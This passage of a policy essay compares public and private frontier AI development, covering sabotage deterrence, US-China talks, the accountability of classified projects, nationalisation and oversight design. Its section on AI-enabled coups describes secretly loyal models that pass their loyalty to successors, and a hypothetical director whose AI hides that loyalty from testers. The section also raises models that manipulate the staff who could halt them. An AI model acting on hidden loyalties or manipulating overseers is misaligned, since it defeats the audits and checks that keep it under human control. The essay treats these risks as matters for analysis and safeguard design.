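They do see one advantage in bringing a country's frontier developers together, since the government would have fewer of them to stop if it later decided to halt. They would like any national project to plan for a possible halt, though its leaders might have to give up a great deal of power.

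### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt also think a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke China, but they have some hope that the threat of attack could act as a deterrent. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired NSCAI, the commission that recommended NAIRR.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical American project in a desert compound that satellites could easily see. In this scenario, China's survival would be at risk if the project lost control of its AI, and China would be at America's mercy if it didn't. China therefore has a reason to disable the project in either case, and the United States has the same reason to disable a Chinese one. The paper calls the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured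 destruction of the Cold War.

A rival state could start with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical attacks on data centres and, in the worst case, a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a country could protect itself by building underground. Building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

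They don't expect this stand-off to remain stable on its own. They say governments should make clear what would provoke an attack, put large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Governments should also let rivals inspect sites, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer products.

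Critics question whether such a stand-off would work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could slow both sides down, but considers a permanent halt implausible. It warns that threats could lead to military escalation. If AI projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be far more dangerous.

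Barnett and Scher add that a government must detect a forbidden project and respond before it succeeds. The government might have months of warning about a huge training run, but none about a small improvement to an existing model. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists yet weak enough for rival governments to see what was happening. Repeated sabotage might also stop working as each side fixed its weaknesses. Many past examples of sabotage come from wartime, so a peacetime attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be a dramatic step.

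Katzke and Futerman predict that a rival would rather attack than accept defeat, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. Katzke and Futerman see this as a reason for a verified agreement, while Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would keep an agreement without a threat behind it.

### How China reacted

The commission's 2024 recommendation is a poor test of how rival states would respond, because no funded programme followed for China to respond to. DeepSeek released its R1 model two months after the recommendation, which was probably too soon to have been prompted by it. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* objected at the time that the recommendation could itself help create a race.

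The Genesis Mission is a better test, since it had a presidential order and a budget and was explicitly compared with the Manhattan Project. On 23 December 2025, a month after Genesis began, China launched an AI agent that can plan research, run simulations and write scientific reports. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) presented the agent as a challenge to Genesis. The agent runs on a network that connects more than 30 supercomputing centres and serves over a thousand institutions.

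The dates suggest that China was already moving to expand AI for science before Genesis. The network began in 2023, and in August 2025 the Chinese government started a national programme, "AI+", that called for AI to speed up science. The Star described Genesis as the US response to that programme. IGCC's *Inside China's AI for Science Strategy* describes a policy of sharing the technology sector's AI resources with research institutions, which resembles the purpose of NAIRR. The Star's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months* (2026) reports that by April 2026 China had doubled its computing capacity for AI in science within two months, without American chips. Competition with Genesis may have sped up this expansion.

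Chinese analysts disagreed about what Genesis was. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025), who directs a technology and security institute at a Chinese state think tank, called the Manhattan label little more than a political rallying point. Li thought Genesis was clearly aimed at China, although the order named no country. But Li described the competition as a "protracted war" rather than a sprint, and expected research budget cuts, electricity shortages and disputes over data to hold Genesis back. An analyst with this view has little reason to recommend a crash programme in response.

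*National Mobilization for the AI Era* (Xin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), written at Fudan University in Shanghai, took the official comparison more seriously. It called Genesis a nationwide mobilisation comparable to Apollo and the Manhattan Project. Both articles are by analysts rather than officials and do not show what Chinese leaders believe, but they do show that informed readers of the same order can disagree about how threatening it is.

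### What the 2026 talks produced

The two governments kept talking after Genesis. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Presidents Trump and Xi then met at the White House and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits.

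The dialogue is officially about "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two countries expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and would alert each other to serious incidents. In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

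The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

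Competition continued throughout. The United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng (2026) found that the dispute over chips remained unresolved in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump rejected global AI rules.

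These are early steps compared with what a trust dilemma requires. AI Frontiers had proposed in 2025 that the two countries begin with a dialogue and then develop ways to verify that neither was building superintelligence. They now have the dialogue, but no one has reported a limit on superintelligence or any inspections. Even the alert channel was vague two days before Shenzhen, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

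Still, the talks suggest that some cooperation is possible. Two governments openly competing over chips agreed to warn each other about accidents, and each has an interest in doing so even with little trust in the other.

### Science programmes and declared AGI projects

The theories predict that rivals would treat a civilian science programme and a declared AGI project differently. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the ordinary wish to stay ahead in technology, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to leave harmless data centres alone. The response to Genesis fits this prediction. China expanded its own scientific computing, its analysts debated what the Americans were doing, and its president kept negotiating. But no government has openly funded a project to reach AGI first, so the prediction that rivals would respond more harshly to such a project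 remains untested.

A rival also has to be able to tell a public AI project from a government AGI project. Genesis makes this harder than necessary by describing mostly scientific work as a race, though its published list of projects offers some reassurance. Secrecy would remove much of that reassurance. Once the invented Lakeside centre had classified part of its work, a foreign intelligence service could not have been sure that the centre was still two years away from trying to build the world's best model, and might have advised its government to start its own project.

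## Is a government project more accountable than a company?

The case for public AI assumes that a government answers to the public, while a company answers to its owners. Outsiders can hold an institution to account only if they can find out what it is doing and some of them have the power to change it. A public computing centre that publishes its user log and gets its money from a legislature meets both conditions. A secret AGI project would belong to the same government, but hardly anyone outside the project could learn enough about it to object.

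### What is left when the work is secret

Americans can check a public body in at least six ways, and secrecy weakens all of them.

| Check | Open programme | Classified project |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters can judge the results | Voters may not know what the project is building |
| Congress | Committees hold public hearings and can cut the budget | Some members get closed briefings; Congress can still cut the budget |
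| Courts | People can sue and demand documents | The government can ask a judge to keep state secrets out of the case |
| Auditors | They publish what they find | Auditors with clearances can look, but the public sees an edited version |
| Press | Reporters can talk to staff and users | Reporters depend on leaks, for which staff can go to prison |
| Records laws | Anyone can request documents | Properly classified documents are exempt |

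Congress keeps the most power, because it has to fund even a secret project. But a senator who hears something alarming in a closed briefing can't tell voters about it, and has to persuade colleagues who also can't discuss it in public.

Auditors can also keep working. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported on how AI can expose personal data and found that federal agencies were falling short on privacy, according to Revolving Door Project's *The U.S. Government Isn’t Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agencies also have their own auditors, called inspectors general, who can demand records and hear from whistleblowers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the defence secretary must send Congress the findings of the department's inspector general twice a year. The public gets them within 60 days, minus anything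 that might threaten national security. She doubts that either kind of auditor has the expertise to judge how an AGI project manages its risks.

Staff on a secret project can object, but they may have nobody to appeal to. In 1945, the committee that advised the president on atomic energy consulted four physicists, who were not full members and whose advice was not binding. Many Manhattan Project scientists disagreed with the four about using the bomb on Japan and said so in a report and a petition. They could not appeal to voters, who did not know the bomb existed, and the government went ahead with the bombing.

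### Who can check a company?

Companies answer to customers, regulators, courts, investors and their own staff. A customer who dislikes a lab's conduct can switch to a competitor, though the victims of an AI disaster may not be its customers. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents, and the company cannot classify them.

Regulators can enforce only the laws they have, and companies help to write those laws. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted, which would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The law would deal with smaller disasters only after they had happened. Ackerman reads the threshold as permission to hurt up to 50 people, but it is not, since victims could presumably still sue.

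Investors can replace managers, but they have little reason to reward a lab for being slower and safer. Schneier and Sanders recall that the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, feared uncontrolled corporate AI and promised that their own labs could be trusted, and argue that market incentives then co-opted both labs. OpenAI's board once dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid in his communications", but he soon returned.

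Staff may be the most useful check on a lab. Ackerman describes Jacob Coxon announcing that he had quit Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who stayed, replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone on a classified project who made such a statement could lose their clearance, and with it their job. Even with such statements from company staff, Ackerman complains that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud.

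An open public programme is therefore easier to hold to account than a company, because people who are neither customers nor shareholders can inspect it and vote on it. A classified project is probably harder to hold to account than a company with competitors, because its staff can say less, its documents are harder to get, and nobody can take their business elsewhere. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that public employees should be the first to deal with a superintelligence, most likely in a classified facility. Their argument relies on public accountability in the setting where it is weakest.

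### The case for nationalisation

In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a November 2025 essay in Forever Wars, Ackerman, a journalist who writes mostly about national security, argued that AI is too important to belong to a few billionaires and that only the state is strong enough to take it from them. He based this argument on the industry's own claims. Altman has compared AI to the atomic bomb, and other industry figures have told Washington that losing the AI race would shift the world's balance of power.

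His plan relies on the Defense Production Act and would go roughly like this:

1. The AI boom ends, and the companies ask the government to rescue them.
2. The president cites their own claims about national security and invokes the act, which makes the government a priority customer.
3. The government offers contracts at prices just above confiscation, or puts the companies into receivership.
4. The companies sue, but by then the military already controls their data centres.

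There are legal obstacles. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and in 1953 Congress did not renew the part of the act that allowed the president to requisition property. Ackerman wants Congress to restore it. If the Supreme Court resisted, he would threaten to add justices. He also expects judges to hesitate before overruling a president who cites national security, as they did in War on Terror cases.

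When Ackerman returned to the subject in October 2026, some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. One pointed out that France paid large sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. Ackerman replied that he would pay the owners nothing, because he sees this as a question of who is sovereign. But the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Reason (2026) raised this objection in June to Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for the government to take half the stock of the major AI companies. The objection applies at least as strongly to taking all of it.

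The larger problem with Ackerman's plan is that it would weaken accountability. He wants the labs to answer to the people, but his method gives them to the president and the military, and depends on judges allowing it. Judges who let one president seize the labs in the name of security would find it harder to stop the next one from using them to spy on political opponents. Ackerman wants socialists to redefine national security as the defence of democracy, but that definition would last only until they lost an election. Schneier and Sanders's plan for national laboratories supervised by Congress provides better accountability, because the president's opponents also have seats there.

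Altman, whose company would be one of the first targets of nationalisation, has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Futurism also quotes him as saying that nationalisation did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory".

### Sacks's warning about "a central government AI"

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill because he feared what a government would do with the technology. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sacks expected nationalisation to speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. Sacks told conservatives that "a central government AI" should worry them more than a central bank digital currency. He expected officials to use it to rewrite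 history, enforce ideological conformity and carry out mass surveillance of Americans. They could also make public benefits depend on approved behaviour, and in that case the United States might beat China in AI but end up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

Sacks's point about benefits is his strongest, because a company can close someone's account but can't stop their state pension or arrest them. His other examples don't depend on who owns the lab. A government can buy surveillance software from a willing supplier, and the owner of a popular chatbot can influence what people believe about history. Sacks's own side was not united, since later the same day Trump spoke favourably about giving the public a share in AI companies.

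The R Street Institute makes a more economic argument against nationalisation. It expects central control to replace competition with licences and reviews, and eventually with a regulated monopoly. Firms would then gain more from political connections than from better products, and a nationalised lab might answer to well-connected contractors instead of voters. But private ownership doesn't prevent this kind of influence. Ackerman's essay describes rival parts of the AI industry trying to outspend each other in the 2026 elections.

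### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Two disputes in 2026 tested how far a private lab can refuse the government and how much power it has over the government. The first was over Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the Pentagon first threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service, then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

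These two measures are hard to reconcile, since the threat implied that Anthropic's models were essential to national defence, while the designation labelled them a danger to it. It is also still unclear how the act could have applied, because a law about whose order a factory must fill first does not obviously let a customer change a supplier's terms of sale.

Anthropic showed that a company can refuse the government, but it lost federal customers by doing so, and the Pentagon could still look elsewhere. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. When one supplier refuses, the government has to pay more or wait longer, but it can still get what it wants unless the others refuse too.

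The refusal also made the disagreement public. Anthropic and the Pentagon were separate organisations with a contract between them, so when they disagreed, each had to defend its position. If the Pentagon had owned the lab, the same disagreement would have been an order to a subordinate, probably a classified one.

The dispute also shows why supporters of public AI worry about private power. Anthropic's unelected managers had set limits on how the US military could use an important technology. Someone who agrees with both limits might still object to another company's. Congress could settle this by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would apply to government and private labs alike.

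A company that refuses may also put its independence at risk. Futurism reports that the journalist Kevin Roose feared the episode was "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation. The chief executive of Palantir, a data company with many military customers, predicted that Silicon Valley would bring nationalisation on itself if it took people's office jobs and also let down the military.

### Mythos and Fable

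The June dispute was over the government's power to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had chosen who could use Mythos, and a hospital left off the list had no vote and no public body to appeal to. A private company had power over something close to public safety, even though it was using that power cautiously.

Anthropic had resisted the Pentagon over contract terms, but it could not keep its newest model on the market when the White House cut off access that June. A government evidently does not have to own a lab to block its models, which weakens the argument that only nationalisation can give the public control over dangerous models.

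Neither decision was very accountable, since Anthropic chose Mythos's users in private and officials seem to have improvised the restrictions. But customers around the world noticed when the model disappeared, so the government had to deal with their complaints. If a state lab had built the model and never released it, there would have been no outside customers to complain.

### When AI replaces the people who could refuse

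The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose because people at the company could say no. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen if leaders no longer needed people who could refuse them. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third official carried out the order, but by then it was widely known.

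Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove this protection:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the designers might not specify what the robots should do if an order is illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone could train a model to appear to serve everyone while working for one person. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
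- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

One person might control an enormous number of AI workers. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ operations per second of computing power by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company would have enough for between one million and ten billion AI workers.

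Replacing researchers with AI would also make wrongdoing much easier to hide. As an invented example, suppose that inserting a secret loyalty takes 20 people, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only two people need to know, that chance rises to 81 per cent. If a single leader can do it with AI alone, no one else is involved who could report it.

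Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which the United States launches a government AGI project, "Project Prometheus", in 2030 and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI that obeys only him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, so he has the AI build a secret loyalty to him into every later system. Outside testers can't detect this loyalty because the project is far ahead of everyone else. The armed forces adopt the systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

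Reeves could just as easily have run a company. Davidson and colleagues think executives at a leading lab are the most likely source of secret loyalties, so their argument gives no general reason to trust companies over governments. It does support having several labs of similar ability, because they can examine each other's models and an army can buy from more than one of them. With a single project, no outsider knows enough to audit its models, and one hidden loyalty could spread to every system the government uses.

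Even a short lead could have this effect. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone will produce as much progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research as in the previous three years. An auditor four months behind would then be like someone using GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page, to inspect the first version of ChatGPT.

All this depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as military strategy and hacking. Davidson and colleagues describe how a coup could happen, but they don't estimate how likely one is or how many leaders would want to seize power. They accept that methods for detecting secret loyalties may improve, and that a single project could reduce racing and make theft harder. But they identify a weakness that governments and companies share. Employees who object are among the few checks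 that can survive secrecy, and both kinds of institution have reasons to automate those employees' jobs.

### Designing a government project that outsiders can check

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, and asks how to make such a project safer if it does. She announces four priorities but sets out only three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to control AI that is smarter than people. It should stay able to give up the rush to AGI if the evidence shows it can't be done safely. It should plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI arrives.

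She then proposes seven safety features. The last column of the table is an assessment of her plan, not part of it.

| Feature | What she proposes | Does it need outside scrutiny? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Regular reports on dangerous capabilities, an emergency channel and protection for dissenters | Partly: dissenters need someone independent to turn to |
| Pauses | Any technical worker can halt a training run | Not for the first halt, but for the decision to resume |
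| Board | Civilian experts approve large training runs and risky uses | Yes: Congress must give it legal power |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the danger | Yes: both teams work for the project |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office tracks rivals and prepares for emergencies, including a coup from inside | Yes: someone must check claims that a rival is close |
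| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey a treaty on AI | Yes: other governments must trust the methods |
| Automated research | The board limits what AI researchers may do and how fast | Yes: the project's own AI can't be the only check |

The pause comes closest to working without outsiders. Hastings-Woodhouse compares it to the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. A designated person who has no contact with the model would carry out the halt, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior staff, so that a saboteur could not stop the project for long.

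Emergency reports could also travel quickly inside the government. In 1959 the United States set up a system called CRITIC for urgent intelligence, and within a year it had cut the time for reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a fast warning doesn't help if the people who receive it are causing the problem.

Dissenters would therefore need a process that their own managers don't control. Hastings-Woodhouse bases hers on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. In her version, a representative would speak for the employee so they could stay anonymous. She would also change the law, which now protects contractors if they report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Such a danger is hard to prove when a model has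 not yet done any harm. One proposal she cites would require only a reasonable belief that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

Her board would be stronger than most government advisory bodies. Technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of its members that it was safe to proceed. They would have to do this before a large training run, after the run's first stage, before staff used the model, and whenever the model gained new permissions. She would base the board's membership on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. That board has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to one party.

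On a full board of five, a two-thirds vote takes four members, so the president's party, with at most three seats, could not approve a training run alone. If two seats were empty, it could, because all three remaining members might belong to that party. To prevent a president from weakening the board by leaving seats empty, Congress would have to require a minimum number of votes.

The board would judge whether a model was technically safe and, as far as possible, leave decisions about its strategic use to others. It could certify a perfectly obedient model and have no say if a president used that model against political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the scope of her plan, though she wants the project to prepare for an attempted coup.

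To address this gap, Davidson and colleagues want legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee any central project, and legislators from every major party to receive information about it. The rules would forbid using its AI to benefit a politician or party, and no official could make the most important decisions alone.

They also suggest technical checks. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. The project could also compute a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which would change if anyone altered the model. It could store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If outsiders held one of these copies, the project's leaders could not tamper with the model unnoticed. However, the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that someone had inserted during training.

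Claims about foreign rivals need outside scrutiny too. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. She proposes keeping the office that tracks China separate from the teams building AGI, so that the builders could not exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. But she suggests putting that office in the Defense Department, which might have its own reasons to exaggerate. Independent analysts with access to the evidence would be a better check.

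Her plan would be hardest to carry out if AI automated the research. She estimates that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it, so a team of ten would have to grow to 300. She wants the project to set a hard limit on the speed-up. Without one, reviewers would soon have to rely on AI to check AI, and an AI from the same project might share the hidden loyalty they were looking for. They would need models of similar ability from an independent lab, but the government might have closed or absorbed every such lab when it created the project.

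## What could keep public AI civic?

Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features are for a project that already aims at AGI. The founders of a public AI centre can act earlier, while its models are too weak for a security agency to want. They have at least five designs to choose from, and most have precedents in other fields of science.

### A civilian purpose fixed in law

The firmest civilian rule is the one European governments wrote for the physics laboratory CERN. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. Directors may accept gifts only if the donor's conditions are consistent with CERN's purposes.

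Every member state must agree in writing before the convention can be amended. If twelve members each had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to allow military work, and decided independently, there would be only a 28 per cent chance that all twelve would agree. But governments' decisions are not independent, because a war can frighten all of them at once, as the loosening of the EU's civilian-use rules showed.

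CERN's rule has also been easy to keep, because armies have little direct use for particle collisions. A good AI model, however, can plan a military operation as readily as an experiment. If a public centre publishes such a model, any army can download it, even if the centre's own purpose and users stay the same.

The US Congress chose a looser arrangement for space. The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958*, which founded NASA, put a civilian agency in charge of American activities in space, except for work on weapons, military operations and defence, which went to the Defense Department. If the two disagree about who should run a project, the president decides.

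The Act separates two organisations but requires them to share information. Congress listed the sharing of militarily valuable discoveries among the aims of the space programme, and set up a liaison committee through which the two sides had to keep each other "fully and currently informed". Such sharing matters more for AI than for rockets, because an official can copy a trained model to another agency in an afternoon, while engineers need years to turn a rocket design into a missile.

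A president who wanted to militarise AI under a law like the Space Act could decide that the next training run was defence work. Outsiders might notice a series of such decisions, or less detailed annual reports, since the Act keeps classified information out of NASA's reports to Congress.

The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 restricted the military funder instead of the civilian laboratory. It barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, thought the department had become too large a funder of ordinary science. By his figures, reported in Physics Today, it was about to spend $311 million a year on basic research of the kind universities do, compared with $277 million from the National Science Foundation.

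The army, navy and air force reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434, according to GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, an audit that Mansfield requested. Only 220 of these used that year's money, and they accounted for about 2 per cent of the research budget. The navy gave up a 14-year-old project on tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough for it to matter.

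The Defense Department gave its reviewers no common guidance, so the outcome depended on who reviewed a project. The navy's first reviewers rejected five of 200 general physics projects, and its final reviewers rejected 47. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later became DARPA, rejected none of its own. GAO thought several of the agency's projects were questionable, including a $9.6 million project on computer tools for behavioural science.

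It is hard to say how much the amendment itself changed. In Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, an air force official said that budget cuts were forcing larger reductions anyway, and that the service used the test mainly to choose what to drop. Support for the rule was also weak in the House, which voted in May 1970 to leave it out of the following year's law.

A rule like Mansfield's would stop a defence department from becoming the general patron of a public AI centre. On its own, the rule could backfire, because defence money would still be available for military projects and a centre short of cash would have to take on military work to get it. In 1970 the government asked for a larger NSF budget, partly to rescue good projects that the military had dropped. A public AI centre would likewise need civilian money ready to replace defence funding.

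### Separate buildings and budgets

A government that needs both open and secret computing can build two sites, as Canada plans to, and give them different operators and budgets.

The Space Act is again the nearest precedent, but it has a gap that founders should avoid. It lets NASA and other federal agencies transfer equipment and supplies to each other without payment. Under a similar clause, a security agency could take 5,000 chips from a public AI centre and neither budget would show it. Separate budgets therefore work only if the two sites must charge each other for transfers and publish the price.

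A government can also transfer a whole facility to another agency. In March 1970, after research cuts, President Nixon announced that NASA's Electronics Research Center in Massachusetts would go to the Department of Transportation on 1 July. Physics Today expected only about 90 of its roughly 250 physicists to stay. Both purposes were civilian, but the expected departures show that a new owner may lose much of a laboratory's staff. A data centre would be easier to convert, because its chips can run whatever software the new owner loads.

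Separation also makes it easier to deprive the civic site of money and chips while the secret one grows. The seven-part test misses this kind of diversion, but comparing the two sites' budgets and the dates each received new chips would reveal it.

### Guaranteed access and published shares

The founding law could also give civilian users outside government a right to a fixed share of the computing, perhaps 80 per cent. It could let expert reviewers choose among their projects and require the centre to publish who used what. Those users could then complain if a defence customer tried to take part of their share.

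CERN must publish audited accounts and at least one annual report, and EU gigafactories must have a yearly audit of how users spent the EU's machine time. Neither requirement is quite enough for AI, because a large change may not show up in the share of machine time.

Suppose a centre has 8,000 old chips and 2,000 new ones, and each new chip does the work of four old ones. The centre can do 16,000 units of work, half of it on the new chips. If a security agency takes all the new chips, the centre can truthfully report that 80 per cent of its chip-hours still go to civilians, even though civilians have lost half the computing work. The law should therefore define the civilian share by computing work instead of chip-hours, and the centre should also report how long each group waits for its jobs to start.

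Secrecy is the other obvious way to get around the rule. A centre may not be able to describe a classified job, but it can still publish how much computing classified jobs used in total. If that figure disappears from the reports, or if a category called "urgent government use" keeps growing, the guarantee is failing.

A duty to publish research also needs an exception. A safety team might find a way to make a model help design a virus, and publishing the instructions would make nobody safer. Someone other than the centre's sponsors should decide whether to withhold such results, and the centre should report how many it has withheld.

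### A limit on capability

A public lab could build applications, test other developers' models and do safety research without trying to build the most capable model itself. This would make the lab much less attractive to a security agency and keep it out of the range where, in the race model, a new competitor raises the risk of disaster.

The limit is hard to write. One way is to cap the computing used to train a model. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders published in June 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify developers of large models. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would reach that threshold in about 290 days and 100,000 chips in about three. A modest public centre could therefore reach it by running one job for most of a year.

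A fixed cap on computing also allows more capable models every year, because engineers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. Under the bill, the Treasury would adjust the threshold annually to correct for this. But a public lab's models would then stay equally capable while other labs' models improved, and might be useless within a few years.

A relative limit avoids that problem. The law could, for example, require the lab to stay a year behind the best private model, so that its models improved as the frontier moved. But companies do not release all their best models, so the lab could not be sure how far behind it was. A relative limit would also still let the lab build systems that would have counted as dangerous a year earlier.

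CERN's members included a similar provision in their convention, though they did not intend it as a ceiling. The convention identifies the laboratory's machines by the energy they reach, from 600 million to about 300 billion electronvolts, and two-thirds of all members must approve any change to a programme's definition. Those energies span a factor of 500, so the provision did not keep the machines small. It did determine whose approval the laboratory needed to build a bigger one, which may be the most a capability limit can do over the long run.

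If the limit failed, the lab's records would show the usual signs of chasing the frontier well before it announced a frontier model.

### Control by a state or by many countries

All of these rules are weaker if the national government that might break them also owns the machines. California is trying public ownership at the state level. In September 2025 it passed a law providing for CalCompute, a public computing service. According to the text at Counsel Stack, the service is to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it and train users. The planners must make reasonable efforts to place it within the University of California.

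The law assigns the planning to a 14-member consortium. It sits within the state's Government Operations Agency, whose secretary appoints eight of the members, as the advocacy website California Compute explains. The consortium's framework is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*. On 1 December 2026, StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* reported that a "CalComputer Consortium" was preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources and workforce needs.

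States are not responsible for nuclear deterrence or for equipping an army with AI, so they have less reason than the federal government to turn a computing centre into a weapons project. California's problem is funding, because the service cannot begin until the legislature pays for it, and the legislature had not done so by May 2026. A state that cannot afford enough chips may accept a federal grant with conditions attached. The University of California also has ties to national security, since it has long helped to run the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. A contract with a federal security agency would be an early warning of mission drift.

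An international laboratory would share control among its member countries. At CERN, richer members pay more but each member state has one vote, so the largest contributor cannot outvote the rest. A similar rule would give an AI laboratory real protection against one country's security agencies, but it would not stop the host country from seizing the chips or a member from leaving to build its own system with what its scientists had learned.

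It would also take time. European governments set up a provisional council for CERN in February 1952, and the convention came into force about two and a half years later, in September 1954. That is quick for a treaty but very slow compared with the pace of AI development.

### Gaining public power in other ways

The public could also gain money from AI, or some control over it, without owning a frontier lab. In 2026, American politicians and executives proposed several ways to do this.

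| Proposal | Money for the public | Control over companies |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's wealth fund | Half the stock of large AI companies | Half the shareholder votes, and seats on boards |
| Trump's "partnership" | Some kind of stake | None described |
| Altman's public equity | A stake below 50 per cent | None described |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | None | A ban on superintelligence, a pause and federal approval |
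| Congress's December bills | None | Testing, and power to block dangerous models |
| Public alignment research | None | None |

Sanders's fund is the most detailed ownership plan. Any company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts would have to issue new shares until the government held half. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and a founder who had owned 10 per cent would then own 5 per cent. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI work within 90 days.

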